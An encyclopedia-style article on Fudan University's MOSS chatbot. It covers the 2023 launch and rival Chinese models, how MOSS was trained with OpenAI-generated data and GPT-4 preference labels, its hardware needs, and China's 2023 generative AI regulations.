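# Fudan University's MOSS and China's early race to build ChatGPT rivals

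## Chinese answers to ChatGPT in early 2023 and the claim to be first

MOSS is a conversational language model from the natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai. The group opened it for public trial on 20 February 2023, less than three months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and just over three weeks before the Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Chinese media called MOSS the country's first answer to ChatGPT, a description that persisted although it is only partly true.

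ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and computer code, and converses in ordinary language. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, and it reached more than 100 million users within two months, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. OpenAI did not support users in mainland China or Hong Kong, as Irene Zhang (2023) noted in *China's ChatGPT Fever*. For a while, small apps inside the messaging service WeChat still offered access without a foreign phone number or a virtual private network (VPN), the usual tool for getting around China's internet controls. Several of these apps shut down in February 2023, CNN reported in *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023), and two cited violations of unspecified laws.

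People in China who wanted a chatbot like ChatGPT therefore had no lawful domestic product to use, and Chinese companies and laboratories hurried to build one. On 13 February, Beijing's city government promised to support leading firms in building models comparable to ChatGPT. Later that month, TechNode counted at least ten Chinese technology companies working on such models, none of which had launched a product.

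### What goes into a ChatGPT-style model

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2023) reported that OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in 2020. Reporters usually gave 175 billion for ChatGPT as well, though the Fudan developers list its size as unknown.

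Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, teaches a model to continue documents. The model learns a good deal of grammar and fact, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. *MOSS*, a paper by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, describes the three steps that turned OpenAI's language model into ChatGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and train a separate preference model to imitate those judgements. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Human examples are expensive and the reinforcement learning is hard to get right, so the Fudan group looked for cheaper substitutes.

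A developer can keep a finished model on its own servers and let people use it through a web page, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can also publish the model's parameters, called open weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Several Chinese groups did both on different dates, which caused much of the confusion about who came first.

### The launch of MOSS

Qiu Xipeng, a professor in Fudan's School of Computer Science who wrote a well-known Chinese textbook on deep learning, led the MOSS group. Sun Tianxiang, a doctoral student, was the main developer. The group had been releasing Chinese language models for download since 2021 and began training large ones in 2022, according to Pandaily's *Fudan University Team Introduces ChatGPT-like Model MOSS*. It then spent another half a year getting them to understand instructions and hold a conversation.

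On 19 January 2023, the team's most exciting day, Sun typed a question in Chinese and MOSS answered it correctly in English. Chinese text then made up less than 0.1% of the training data, and nobody had taught the model to translate. The university's newspaper reported in *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023) that Qiu could not sleep that night.

A month later, on the evening of Monday 20 February, Qiu announced that MOSS was online for testing. The name comes from *The Wandering Earth 2*, a Chinese science fiction film that was then a box-office hit, in which MOSS is a quantum supercomputer that masterminds global projects and crises. Xu and Wang reported in *ChatGPT-like chatbot by Fudan team triggers frenzy* that some people thought the name was clickbait. The announcement drew tens of millions of hits on the social network Weibo, and the MOSS site crashed within hours.

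Accounts differ on how open the site was. Qian (2023), in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing*, reported that testers already needed an invitation code on launch day, which they could get by adding a phone number to a waiting list, and that many saw only a notice that the server was overloaded. But TechNode attributed the invitation list to the crash. By Tuesday, the team had closed the site to the general public. The MOSS team's project page (2023) described a plan to invite tens of thousands of people, who would fill in a survey and receive a code by email.

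The team apologised the same day. In a statement carried by NDTV in *ChatGPT-Like Platform In China Crashes Just After Launch, Team Apologises* (2023), it called MOSS "still a very immature model" and wrote that an academic laboratory could not produce one close to ChatGPT in ability. It blamed the crash on too little computing power and engineering experience. On the project page, the team described MOSS as "a conversational language model like ChatGPT" but acknowledged that it "still lags far behind ChatGPT", which it attributed to a lack of good data, computing resources and model capacity.

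MOSS had 16 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of the number Qiu gave for ChatGPT. The MOSS team warned that a model this small lacked enough knowledge of the world and would sometimes give false information. It was also weak in Chinese. A journalist from the *Shanghai Observer* who tried it before the crash found its English better, and the team explained that the underlying model had been trained on more than 300 billion English words but only about 30 billion Chinese ones.

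Zhang Qi, a core member of the team, told the news outlet Yicai that the main reason for opening MOSS was to gather real data from users, and the trial did so despite the model's poor answers. Sun and colleagues later reported that the web application had collected 100,000 user prompts, which they used in training the next version.

### Was MOSS the first?

The press made several different claims about how MOSS was first. China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, called it "the first large-scale conversational language model in China" and also the first ChatGPT-like software unveiled there. Qian, writing for Yicai, made the narrower claim that it was the first ChatGPT-like chatbot a Chinese developer had released to the public, ahead of Baidu and other projects. Fudan University's newspaper later described MOSS as the first open-source large model launched in the country. Its developers, Sun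 and colleagues, were more cautious in their own paper, calling it "one of the pioneer conversational LLMs".

China Daily's first wording is wrong. In September 2021, *PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021) presented a Baidu dialogue model with up to 11 billion parameters, trained on Chinese and English conversations from social media. The model was plainly conversational, and it was large by any standard that would count MOSS as large. MOSS was also not early among large Chinese language models. The server maker Inspur launched Yuan 1.0, with 245.7 billion parameters, in October 2021, although it admitted in February 2023 that the model still fell short of ChatGPT and was not ready for mass use, according to TechNode's *Inspur says Yuan 1.0 not ready for mass deployment* (2023).

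PLATO-XL is weaker evidence against the claim about ChatGPT-like software. Baidu's researchers aimed it mainly at chitchat, with some work on conversations that use outside knowledge or complete a set task. That makes it a different product from a general assistant that writes essays or programs on request. Baidu had not released any of the Chinese PLATO versions as open source, according to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022). But people outside the company had evidently talked to one of them, since a Chinese business reporter, translated by Irene Zhang, compared Plato to a low-class internet troll.

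ChatYuan is harder to reconcile with MOSS's claim to be first. Yuanyu, a company in Hangzhou, launched this chatbot on 3 February 2023, seventeen days before MOSS, and advertised it as able to answer questions in fields from law to health and to help with writing. Taiwan News reported that it was suspended after three days. The Global Voices article *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* gave the figure as six days and dated the suspension notice to 9 February. The notice cited a violation of regulations, while a later one cited system maintenance.

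Users had meanwhile shared screenshots of ChatYuan's answers. Its answer about the economy listed weak investment, a property bubble and pollution, and concluded that there was no room for optimism. Another answer called Russia's military action in Ukraine a war of aggression. Reports conflict on how it responded to questions about Xi Jinping. Taiwan News showed an answer praising "a great leader", while Global Voices described a test in which a question about Xi returned only a message that the entry contained forbidden terms. The reports could both be accurate if the filter caught some phrasings and missed others, or if the company tightened it during the week. Many observers believed the answer about the economy led to the suspension, but Yuanyu never confirmed this.

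The downloadable version of ChatYuan has about 780 million parameters, a twentieth of the size of MOSS, according to *ChatYuan-large on Ascend NPU*, by a developer who posts as weixin_72661020. The file that Yuanyu published under the name ClueAI, as *ChatYuan-large-v1*, is 3.13 gigabytes, which fits that number at the common rate of four bytes per parameter. It is not certain whether the suspended service ran on this model.

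On an ordinary reading, ChatYuan was the first ChatGPT-style chatbot that the Chinese public could try, ahead of MOSS. Its first version already answered questions in context and did creative writing, and nobody who used the phrase "ChatGPT-like" in February 2023 set a minimum size for it. One could argue that so small a model does not belong in the comparison, and the product's history lends this some support. Alibaba Cloud's *快速使用*, a guide for developers, lists code generation, English conversation and the refusal of harmful requests as additions in ChatYuan's second version, while MOSS offered all three at its launch.

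The claim about open source is weaker. The MOSS team released its code, data and models on 21 April 2023, three weeks later than planned. By then ChatGLM-6B, a 6.2-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, had been available for more than five weeks. Peng Zhang (2023) of Zhipu AI, in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, dates its release to 14 March; Sun and colleagues date ChatGLM to 13 March. ChatYuan was probably earlier still. The upload history of ClueAI's *ChatYuan-large-v1-paddle* (2023) begins on 17 January, though the files may not have been public from that date.

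Even so, the belief persisted among specialists. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *SuperCLUE*, a comparison of Chinese models, that some consider MOSS the first open-source ChatGPT-like Chinese model. People most likely conflated the February trial with the April release because the team had promised from the start to publish its work.

MOSS has a good case for having beaten the large companies. Feng reported in *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot* that Baidu founder Robin Li presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March. That was 24 days after the MOSS trial opened. Zhipu AI also began its public test of ChatGLM in mid-March. Peng Zhang still calls ChatGLM "the first available Chat-LLM in China", but his own dates support that claim only if one discounts MOSS because its trial closed so quickly.

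A start-up, MiniMax, had reached the public before any of them. It began early testing of Glow, a chatbot app, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*. The company was then working on a language model with 30 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as MOSS. Glow disappeared from app stores in March 2023 without an official explanation. Its users created AI characters and talked to them for company, so it resembled a role-playing game more than ChatGPT. Even so, MOSS was not the first chatbot to introduce Chinese users to a large language model.

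MOSS was the first ChatGPT-style model that a Chinese university opened to the public, and it appeared before those of Baidu, Alibaba and the other large companies. Even this claim, which is narrower than the one in the headlines, needs qualifying, because the trial was open to everyone for a few hours at most, whereas ChatYuan stayed online for days.

The main releases between November 2022 and May 2023 ran as follows.

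| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Sun and colleagues |
| 17 January 2023 | Yuanyu uploads the weights of ChatYuan | ClueAI |
| 3 February | Yuanyu opens the ChatYuan service, then suspends it within days | Global Voices |
| 20 February | Fudan opens the MOSS trial | MOSS team |
| 14 March | Zhipu AI starts testing ChatGLM; ChatGLM-6B appears with open weights | Peng Zhang |
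| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot | Feng |
| 11 April | Alibaba announces Qwen | Sun and colleagues |
| 21 April | Fudan releases the code, data and weights of MOSS | MOSS team |
| May | Zhipu AI adds VisualGLM, which also handles images | Peng Zhang |

Xu and colleagues included SparkDesk, a chatbot from the speech technology company iFlytek, in their 2023 comparison.

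## How the Fudan group built MOSS with limited computing power

OpenAI had not published how it made ChatGPT, so Qiu's group had to work out a method from the few public details. In an account carried by EEPW's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS!* (2023), Sun recalled that the group had no computing power but thought it could try to construct data.

The group made three versions in about four months. It tested the first, OpenChat 001, internally in January 2023, ran the February trial on MOSS 002 and published MOSS 003 in April. The fullest descriptions of the April version are in the 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues and the model card (a document that developers publish alongside a model) for *moss-moon-003-sft*, which the group released under the name OpenMOSS.

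### Starting from an American model

Sun and colleagues wanted a base model with more than 10 billion parameters, because research at the time suggested that abilities such as following instructions appear only above roughly that size. They also wanted it to be small enough to fine-tune on a single machine with eight A100s, the Nvidia chips then common in training large models. A model with 16 billion parameters met both conditions. The group found no suitable Chinese model to start from, and it had struggled to turn purely Chinese models into a general assistant.

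It therefore began with CodeGen, a model of the same size that the American software company Salesforce had released in 2022 for writing programs. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's training on Google's chips, first on a large English collection called the Pile, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on more Python code. The Fudan group continued training from the resulting parameters, which is much faster than starting with random numbers. It expected the model to learn most of its general knowledge from English text, and grammar and cultural concepts from Chinese text.

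Sun and colleagues list 677 billion tokens of training text, of which about 15% are Chinese.

| Dataset | Content | Tokens (billions) | Share | In CodeGen's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mostly English text | 386.3 | 57.1% | Yes |
| BigQuery | Code in six languages | 119.2 | 17.6% | Yes |
| BigPython | Python code | 71.7 | 10.6% | Yes |
| Baidu Baike | Chinese online encyclopedia | 4.5 | 0.7% | No |
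| Chinese web | Chinese web pages | 95.4 | 14.1% | No |

The counts for the Pile, BigQuery and BigPython exactly match those reported by Nijkamp and colleagues. CodeGen had therefore already been trained on about 85% of the text in the table before the Fudan group started working with it.

CodeGen also had an English vocabulary, which tends to split a single Chinese character into several tokens and so slows the model down when it reads or writes Chinese. The group built a Chinese vocabulary from about 20 gigabytes of text and added it to CodeGen's, bringing the total to 60,000 entries, about 30% of them Chinese. After training, Sun and colleagues found that the model could state facts in Chinese that had appeared only in English in its training text. They took this as support for their plan, but they don't report how often the model could do this.

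### 128 chips for two months

Pre-training took two months on 128 A100s, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory provided. Qiu told Wen Hui Bao in July 2023 that a single machine for this kind of work cost more than 1 million yuan, which ordinary research institutes could not afford. If he meant the usual eight-chip machine, 128 chips would require sixteen machines, at a total cost of at least 16 million yuan.

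By then, such chips were also hard to buy in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced on 7 October 2022 that the United States would restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. Nvidia and AMD had received notices about new licence requirements in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The control on high-performance chips took effect on 21 October, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*, and it covered the A100.

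The export controls did not stop Chinese laboratories from using chips they already had, so the Fudan laboratory had most likely bought its A100s earlier. Nvidia designed the A800 as a substitute for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits, and OpenMOSS says MOSS can run on either chip. Export Compliance Daily reported that a later American rule covered the A800 too.

How much computing the Fudan group itself did is harder to establish. The usual estimate of the arithmetic operations in training is

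operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, as Chen, Li and Li (2024) note in their course slides, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. With 16 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens, that comes to about 6.7 × 10²² operations, and the model card gives 6.67 × 10²².

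However, the card states that the group added only 100 billion Chinese and 20 billion English tokens after CodeGen. Those 120 billion tokens account for about 1.2 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of the total. CodeGen's datasets contain 577 billion tokens, and adding 120 billion gives 697 billion, so the card's figure of 700 billion almost certainly includes Salesforce's training text. The figure probably also understates Salesforce's contribution. Nijkamp and colleagues list 650,000 training steps of 2 million tokens each for their largest model, or 1.3 trillion tokens, so CodeGen went through its data more than once.

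The chip time suggests the larger estimate. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used in training, so 128 of them could perform about 2.1 × 10²³ in 60 days. The larger estimate is 32% of that maximum, a normal rate for a training run of this kind. The smaller one is only 6%, which would be poor unless the group trained on its text several times or spent much of the two months on failed runs and other experiments. Sun and colleagues write that they trained on the whole 677-billion-token collection, which would fit the larger estimate but is hard to reconcile with the card. The published documents therefore leave the group's own share unclear.

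### Conversations written by OpenAI's models

The group wanted MOSS to be helpful, honest and harmless, aims that the American company Anthropic had used for its own models. The team explained on its project page that MOSS should help people with language tasks, answer truthfully, and avoid biased or harmful replies. The training data covered honesty more narrowly, and Sun and colleagues mainly checked whether the model could correctly state facts about itself, such as its name and developer.

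The Fudan group wrote 188 short prompts by hand, roughly half in English and half in Chinese, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model produce the rest instead of paying people to write example answers. The group showed the model eight sample prompts, asked for eight more, and repeated this with different samples. Because the new prompts soon drifted from the original ones, the first 50 rounds used only handwritten samples. This produced more than 1.1 million prompts.

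This approach did not work for harmful requests, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to avoid such material and the model tended not to write questions about, say, robbing a bank. The group instead took nearly 39,000 English prompts that people had written to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour.

Text-davinci-003 then wrote both sides of each conversation, which ran for up to ten turns. Its instructions described an assistant called MOSS, born in Shanghai on 7 February 2023, that gave detailed, well-organised replies of 50 to 300 words and explained its refusals. The instructions also described a user who wrote briefly and asked probing follow-up questions. Fine-tuning on these conversations needed only one machine with eight A100s.

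The team learned from the February trial that Chinese users' requests differed from OpenAI's published examples, according to EEPW. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts collected, 53.1% were open questions, 13.5% concerned code and 7.4% were casual chat. The group picked about 10,000 as new samples and repeated the process with gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model OpenAI had just begun selling to developers. This produced about 1.1 million conversations for the April version.

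Sun and colleagues write that this training data had the same distribution as real requests, but the two differ considerably in their own counts. Role-playing made up 5% of what users typed but 23% of the new conversations. Writing tasks made up another 32% of the new conversations. Open questions made up more than half of real use but are not listed as a category in the new data. Some may have been counted in other categories, and the group chose its samples partly for difficulty. Even so, MOSS probably learned more from the new data about writing and role-playing than about answering the factual questions that people mostly asked.

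The method also made MOSS dependent on OpenAI, the company the group was trying to match. Sun rejected the charge that MOSS was a distilled ChatGPT, meaning a smaller model trained to copy its answers, and pointed out that gpt-3.5-turbo did not exist when MOSS 002 finished training. This is a fair defence of MOSS 002, the February version, only in a narrow sense, because it learned from text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. The defence does not cover the April version, which was trained on gpt-3.5-turbo's answers.

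OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (March 2023 version) prohibited customers from using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also allowed use only in supported places, which did not include mainland China. MOSS was a free research model, but it arguably competed with OpenAI because the team had introduced it as a model like ChatGPT and was willing to license it for commercial use. The group already had the data for the first two versions of MOSS when the March terms appeared, but it was still preparing the third.

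### Quality labels instead of reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate all of them, good and mediocre alike. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which requires running several additional models during training. The Fudan group used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in place of human judges, and replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler procedure it called preference-aware training.

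The Fudan group first prepared 113,000 conversations and collected six alternative final answers for each. One came from MOSS and the other five from OpenAI models ranging from the small, weak text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then picked the better answer in each of the 15 possible pairs.

The group then trained a preference model to give each answer a score that agreed with GPT-4's choices. Training minimised the following quantity, called the loss:

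L(θ) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here x is the conversation so far, y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one. The score r depends on the preference model's parameters θ, E is the average over all pairs, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, but if it scores the winner 2 points below, σ gives 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores.

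The best preference model agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of pairs it had not seen in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large differences in quality among the six models, which made the answers easy to compare. They had chosen different models because in early trials even gpt-3.5-turbo had struggled to rank several answers from the same model.

The preference model next scored the final answers in 100,000 of the existing training conversations. The group sorted these answers by score into six bands, labelled them 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and placed each label directly before its answer. In one published example, the reply to a user who asks what MOSS can do is labelled 60. Further fine-tuning on such examples teaches the model what kind of answer goes with each label. When a user asks something, the software inserts the label 100, and MOSS produces the kind of answer that followed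 that label in training.

This design has a weakness. The preference model had learned to tell strong models from weak ones, but in those conversations it had to grade many answers that all came from gpt-3.5-turbo. Its accuracy on this harder task is unknown.

For comparison, the group also trained MOSS with reinforcement learning. That version tried to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

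where the fraction compares how likely an answer is under the new model and under the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term, with β set to 0.02, discourages the new model from straying too far in pursuit of a high score.

On 1,200 user prompts kept out of training, both versions did better than the model with supervised fine-tuning alone. They were nearly level with each other, with wins, ties and losses each between 31% and 36%. The labels therefore gave about the same benefit with less computing power, at least compared with the group's own attempt at reinforcement learning. The MOSS model that people could download in April had only supervised fine-tuning, and the model card lists the preference-trained versions as coming "in the near future".

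### Teaching MOSS to use tools

The group gave the April version of MOSS four outside tools: a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator. These were meant to make up for the model's limited knowledge and for the arithmetic mistakes common in language models of that time. The group again used OpenAI's models to generate the training conversations. Sun and colleagues report 650,000 conversations, while the model card lists about 300,000.

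Users can switch each tool on or off, and the software records the settings in the text that MOSS receives before the conversation. Suppose the calculator is on and a user asks for the perimeter of a pentagon with sides of 120, 80, 150, 180 and 240 centimetres. MOSS first writes a short note that this is a calculation and that it needs to add the sides. It then writes a command containing the sum 120+80+150+180+240 and stops. The surrounding software runs the command and appends the result, 770, to the text. MOSS runs again on this longer text and replies that the perimeter is 770 centimetres.

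The group tested the switches by asking MOSS new questions that each called for a particular tool, once with the tool on and once with it off.

| Tool | Called when on | Called when off |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 99.3% | 3.93% |
| Calculator | 89.2% | 28.67% |
| Equation solver | 52.3% | 7.7% |

Search worked almost perfectly, and it was the most important tool because so many users asked factual questions. MOSS missed nearly half the questions that needed the equation solver, and Sun and colleagues suspect this is because people phrase such problems in too many different ways. When the calculator was turned off, MOSS still tried to use it more than a quarter of the time, so a question that looked like arithmetic could lead the model to ignore the setting. This did little harm in practice because the software can ignore calls to disabled tools.

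The tools made MOSS's answers to factual questions and mathematical problems more accurate, but it still sometimes chose the wrong command or failed to combine search results properly. The switch test does not measure how often MOSS calls tools unnecessarily, because every question in it required a tool.

### The cost of running MOSS

A finished model needs chips for as long as people use it. At the usual precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the parameters of MOSS take up about 32 gigabytes. The model also has to keep intermediate results for every token of the conversation, so its memory use grows as the exchange gets longer. OpenMOSS lists these minimum requirements for the April version, for one conversation at a time:

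| Precision | Loading the model | One exchange | Full length (2,048 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 31 GB | 42 GB | 81 GB |
| 8-bit | 16 GB | 24 GB | 46 GB |
| 4-bit | 7.8 GB | 12 GB | 26 GB |

A single full-length conversation at 16-bit precision needs slightly more memory than the 80 gigabytes on the largest A100, an expensive chip. Storing the parameters less precisely lets short exchanges run on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. These requirements were a serious obstacle to running a free public service. After the launch crash, the team's servers could handle tens of thousands of users at most, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023).

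Eight students formed the core team. Qiu told Fudan University's newspaper that MOSS differed from ChatGPT in its smaller size and in how quickly the team could improve it with data from users, though Qiu thought its reasoning was rather good. Qiu wanted better Chinese text, more conversations with real users, and specialists to help design training on values. Qiu also expected a model with 50 to 100 billion parameters to be much more capable. At 16-bit precision, the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model would take up 200 gigabytes, so just loading it would require three of the largest A100s.

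Qiu also saw an advantage in MOSS's small size, since a company could run the model on its own servers and adapt it with its own data. After the April release, much of the group's work aimed to reduce the hardware needed for such adaptation. In June 2023 it published LOMO, a method that cut the memory needed for training to 10.8% of the previous amount, Wen Hui Bao reported. LOMO made it possible to fine-tune all the parameters of a 65-billion-parameter model, four times the size of MOSS, on a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

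## What the 2023 rules required before a chatbot could open to the public

When MOSS opened in February 2023, China had no regulation specifically for generative AI, but one set of rules already covered chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, proposed much stricter rules in April and issued a milder final version with six other government bodies in July.

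### The rules in force when MOSS opened

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023, six weeks before the MOSS trial. They govern "deep synthesis", the use of techniques such as deep learning to create text, images, sound or video. The definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, according to the English text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

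A provider had to verify its users' real identities, for instance through their mobile phone numbers. It also had to screen what users typed and what the system produced, keep logs, and report illegal content to the authorities. If a "smart dialogue" service could mislead people, the provider had to label its output conspicuously. People joining the MOSS waiting list were asked for a phone number, which could have been used to verify their identities, but collecting phone numbers is also ordinary for a waiting list.

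Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also had to complete a security assessment and an official filing. App stores had to check for both. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services and referred their developers to these provisions, according to Xie and Zhao (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

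Regulators also gave instructions privately. On 22 February, two days after MOSS opened, Nikkei Asia reported that they had told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third parties. It also reported that technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching similar services. The Business Post carried the story in *Don’t offer ChatGPT services* (2023), attributing it to people with direct knowledge and linking the order to alarm in Beijing over ChatGPT's uncensored replies. The Georgetown Security Studies Review names Alibaba instead of Ant. Tech Wire Asia (2023) noted that China Daily had shortly before shared a post warning that ChatGPT could help the American government spread disinformation.

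None of these accounts mentions universities, and the MOSS team had closed its site to the general public the day before the Nikkei report because of the crash. So there is no good evidence that regulators shut MOSS down, though they may have shut down ChatYuan.

### From the April draft to the July rules

The Cyberspace Administration published its draft on 11 April 2023. Gordon (2023) reported in *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I* that Alibaba announced the same day that it would build its new chatbot into all its services. Fudan released the weights of MOSS ten days later, while the draft was still open to change. According to Peking University's copy of the official text, the Cyberspace Administration adopted the final version at a meeting on 23 May. Seven government bodies issued it in July as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial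 Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August.

The table compares the draft rules, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (*Translation*, 2023), with the final rules (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
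| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve the same qualities |
| After a bad answer | Filter it, and retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Stop illegal content promptly, correct the model by means such as retraining, and report to the authorities |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warning, official criticism or order to correct; in grave cases, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, official criticism or order to correct; in serious cases, suspension |
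| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Only services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization |

No language model of the time could have met the draft's accuracy standard, because a single wrong date would have put a provider in breach. Under the final rules, providers must try to make answers accurate but need not guarantee accuracy. The rules still prohibit "fake and harmful information," so a false answer that officials considered harmful could get a provider in trouble.

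The three-month deadline had a similar flaw. Fine-tuning makes an unwanted answer less likely but can't guarantee that it will never return, because users can phrase the same question in countless ways. The final version dropped the deadline and narrowed the duty to illegal content, but added a duty to report that content. Removing the fine had a limited effect because both versions first apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws.

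The final rules also require providers to use training data and base models "that have lawful sources", but do not specify whether text obtained against a foreign company's terms of use qualifies. The omission would have mattered for MOSS, which was trained on OpenAI's output.

The final rules kept the draft's political requirements. Both versions require providers to respect the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that promotes subversion or separatism. The draft also banned content that might disrupt the "economic order", a phrase broad enough to cover ChatYuan's pessimistic answer about the Chinese economy. The final text dropped that ban but added one on content that harms the nation's image, which could cover the same answer.

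### Security assessment and filing

The Interim Measures do not define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization". The terms likely cover a chatbot that answers anyone's questions about politics and current affairs, but probably not a tool that only removes noise from recordings.

Filing now means two separate procedures, which Guangzhou's city government explains in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. One of them, algorithm filing, comes from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The provider submits its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm, a report assessing the algorithm's safety, and a description for publication. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so the regulation, read literally, would allow a provider to open first and file afterwards.

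To file a model, the provider applies to the internet regulator in its province, which forwards the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. If the service passes, the Cyberspace Administration publishes its name and filing number. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only a security assessment and algorithm filing, but in practice model filing became a form of approval before launch.

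Events in the summer of 2023 suggest that algorithm filing alone was not enough. In June, the regulator published a list of 41 entries for AI-generated content, including some from companies affiliated with Baidu and Alibaba, TechNode (2023) reported. A month later, neither company had released its generative AI tools to the public, according to Fortune (2023). The June entries also covered uses such as voice synthesis and customer service, so some may not have concerned chatbots.

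### Where the research exemption stops

Article 2 exempts industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services" to the public in mainland China. The exemption applies equally to company and university laboratories, and a university loses it once it offers the public a service.

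Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of Han Kun write in *平衡与发展* that this greatly reduced the burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use such tools internally. It may also have resolved an ambiguity in the draft, which Huang and colleagues translate as covering research and development in general. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering research and development only when they lead to a public service.

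A university that only publishes a model's weights, as Fudan did with MOSS on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, generates no text for anyone, since whoever downloads the model has to run it. The exemption most likely applies, although the Interim Measures never mention open weights and define providers as those offering services through programmable interfaces "and other means". The university could still count as a "technical supporter" under the deep synthesis provisions, which have their own requirements for training data and filing. Whoever puts the model online for the public takes on the duties of a provider. Alibaba Cloud, for example, offered the April version of MOSS to developers through its own programming interface.

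A university that runs a public chatbot website is a provider under the rules, even if the site is free and experimental. Fudan ran such a site, and OSCHINA, a Chinese software news site, listed a web address for trying MOSS on the day the weights appeared. From 15 August, such a site needed a user agreement, a complaints channel and, if it could influence public opinion, a security assessment and filing. It also could not illegally keep inputs that identified the user, so a university collecting prompts for training, as Fudan had done in February, would have had to handle them carefully. A test among colleagues is clearly internal, but the rules do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover trials by invitation like the one the MOSS team had planned for tens of thousands of strangers.

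A company that sells a chatbot to consumers loses the exemption at launch and must meet all the duties. If it builds the chatbot on another firm's filed model, it can use a lighter procedure called registration, which the local regulator handles. A company that supplies a tool solely for a client's internal use has a stronger case that the rules don't apply to it, although selling access through an API can make it a provider.

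### The first approvals

On 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect, the first group of approved models opened to the public. China Daily listed eight organisations: Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone that day, and Baichuan and Zhipu AI followed, according to DW's *China* (2023).

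The two academic bodies were state-backed research institutes rather than universities. Yicai reported that the Academy's model was Zidong Taichu and the Shanghai laboratory's was Intern. A person familiar with the matter told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the Academy had permission but had not yet launched its service. Tsinghua University was represented indirectly through Zhipu AI, which it backed.

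There is no known record of Fudan registering MOSS, though only the regulator's complete list of names could confirm that it didn't. OpenMOSS still offers the weights for download in 2026, which would not require registration under the interpretation above.

### Delay and relief

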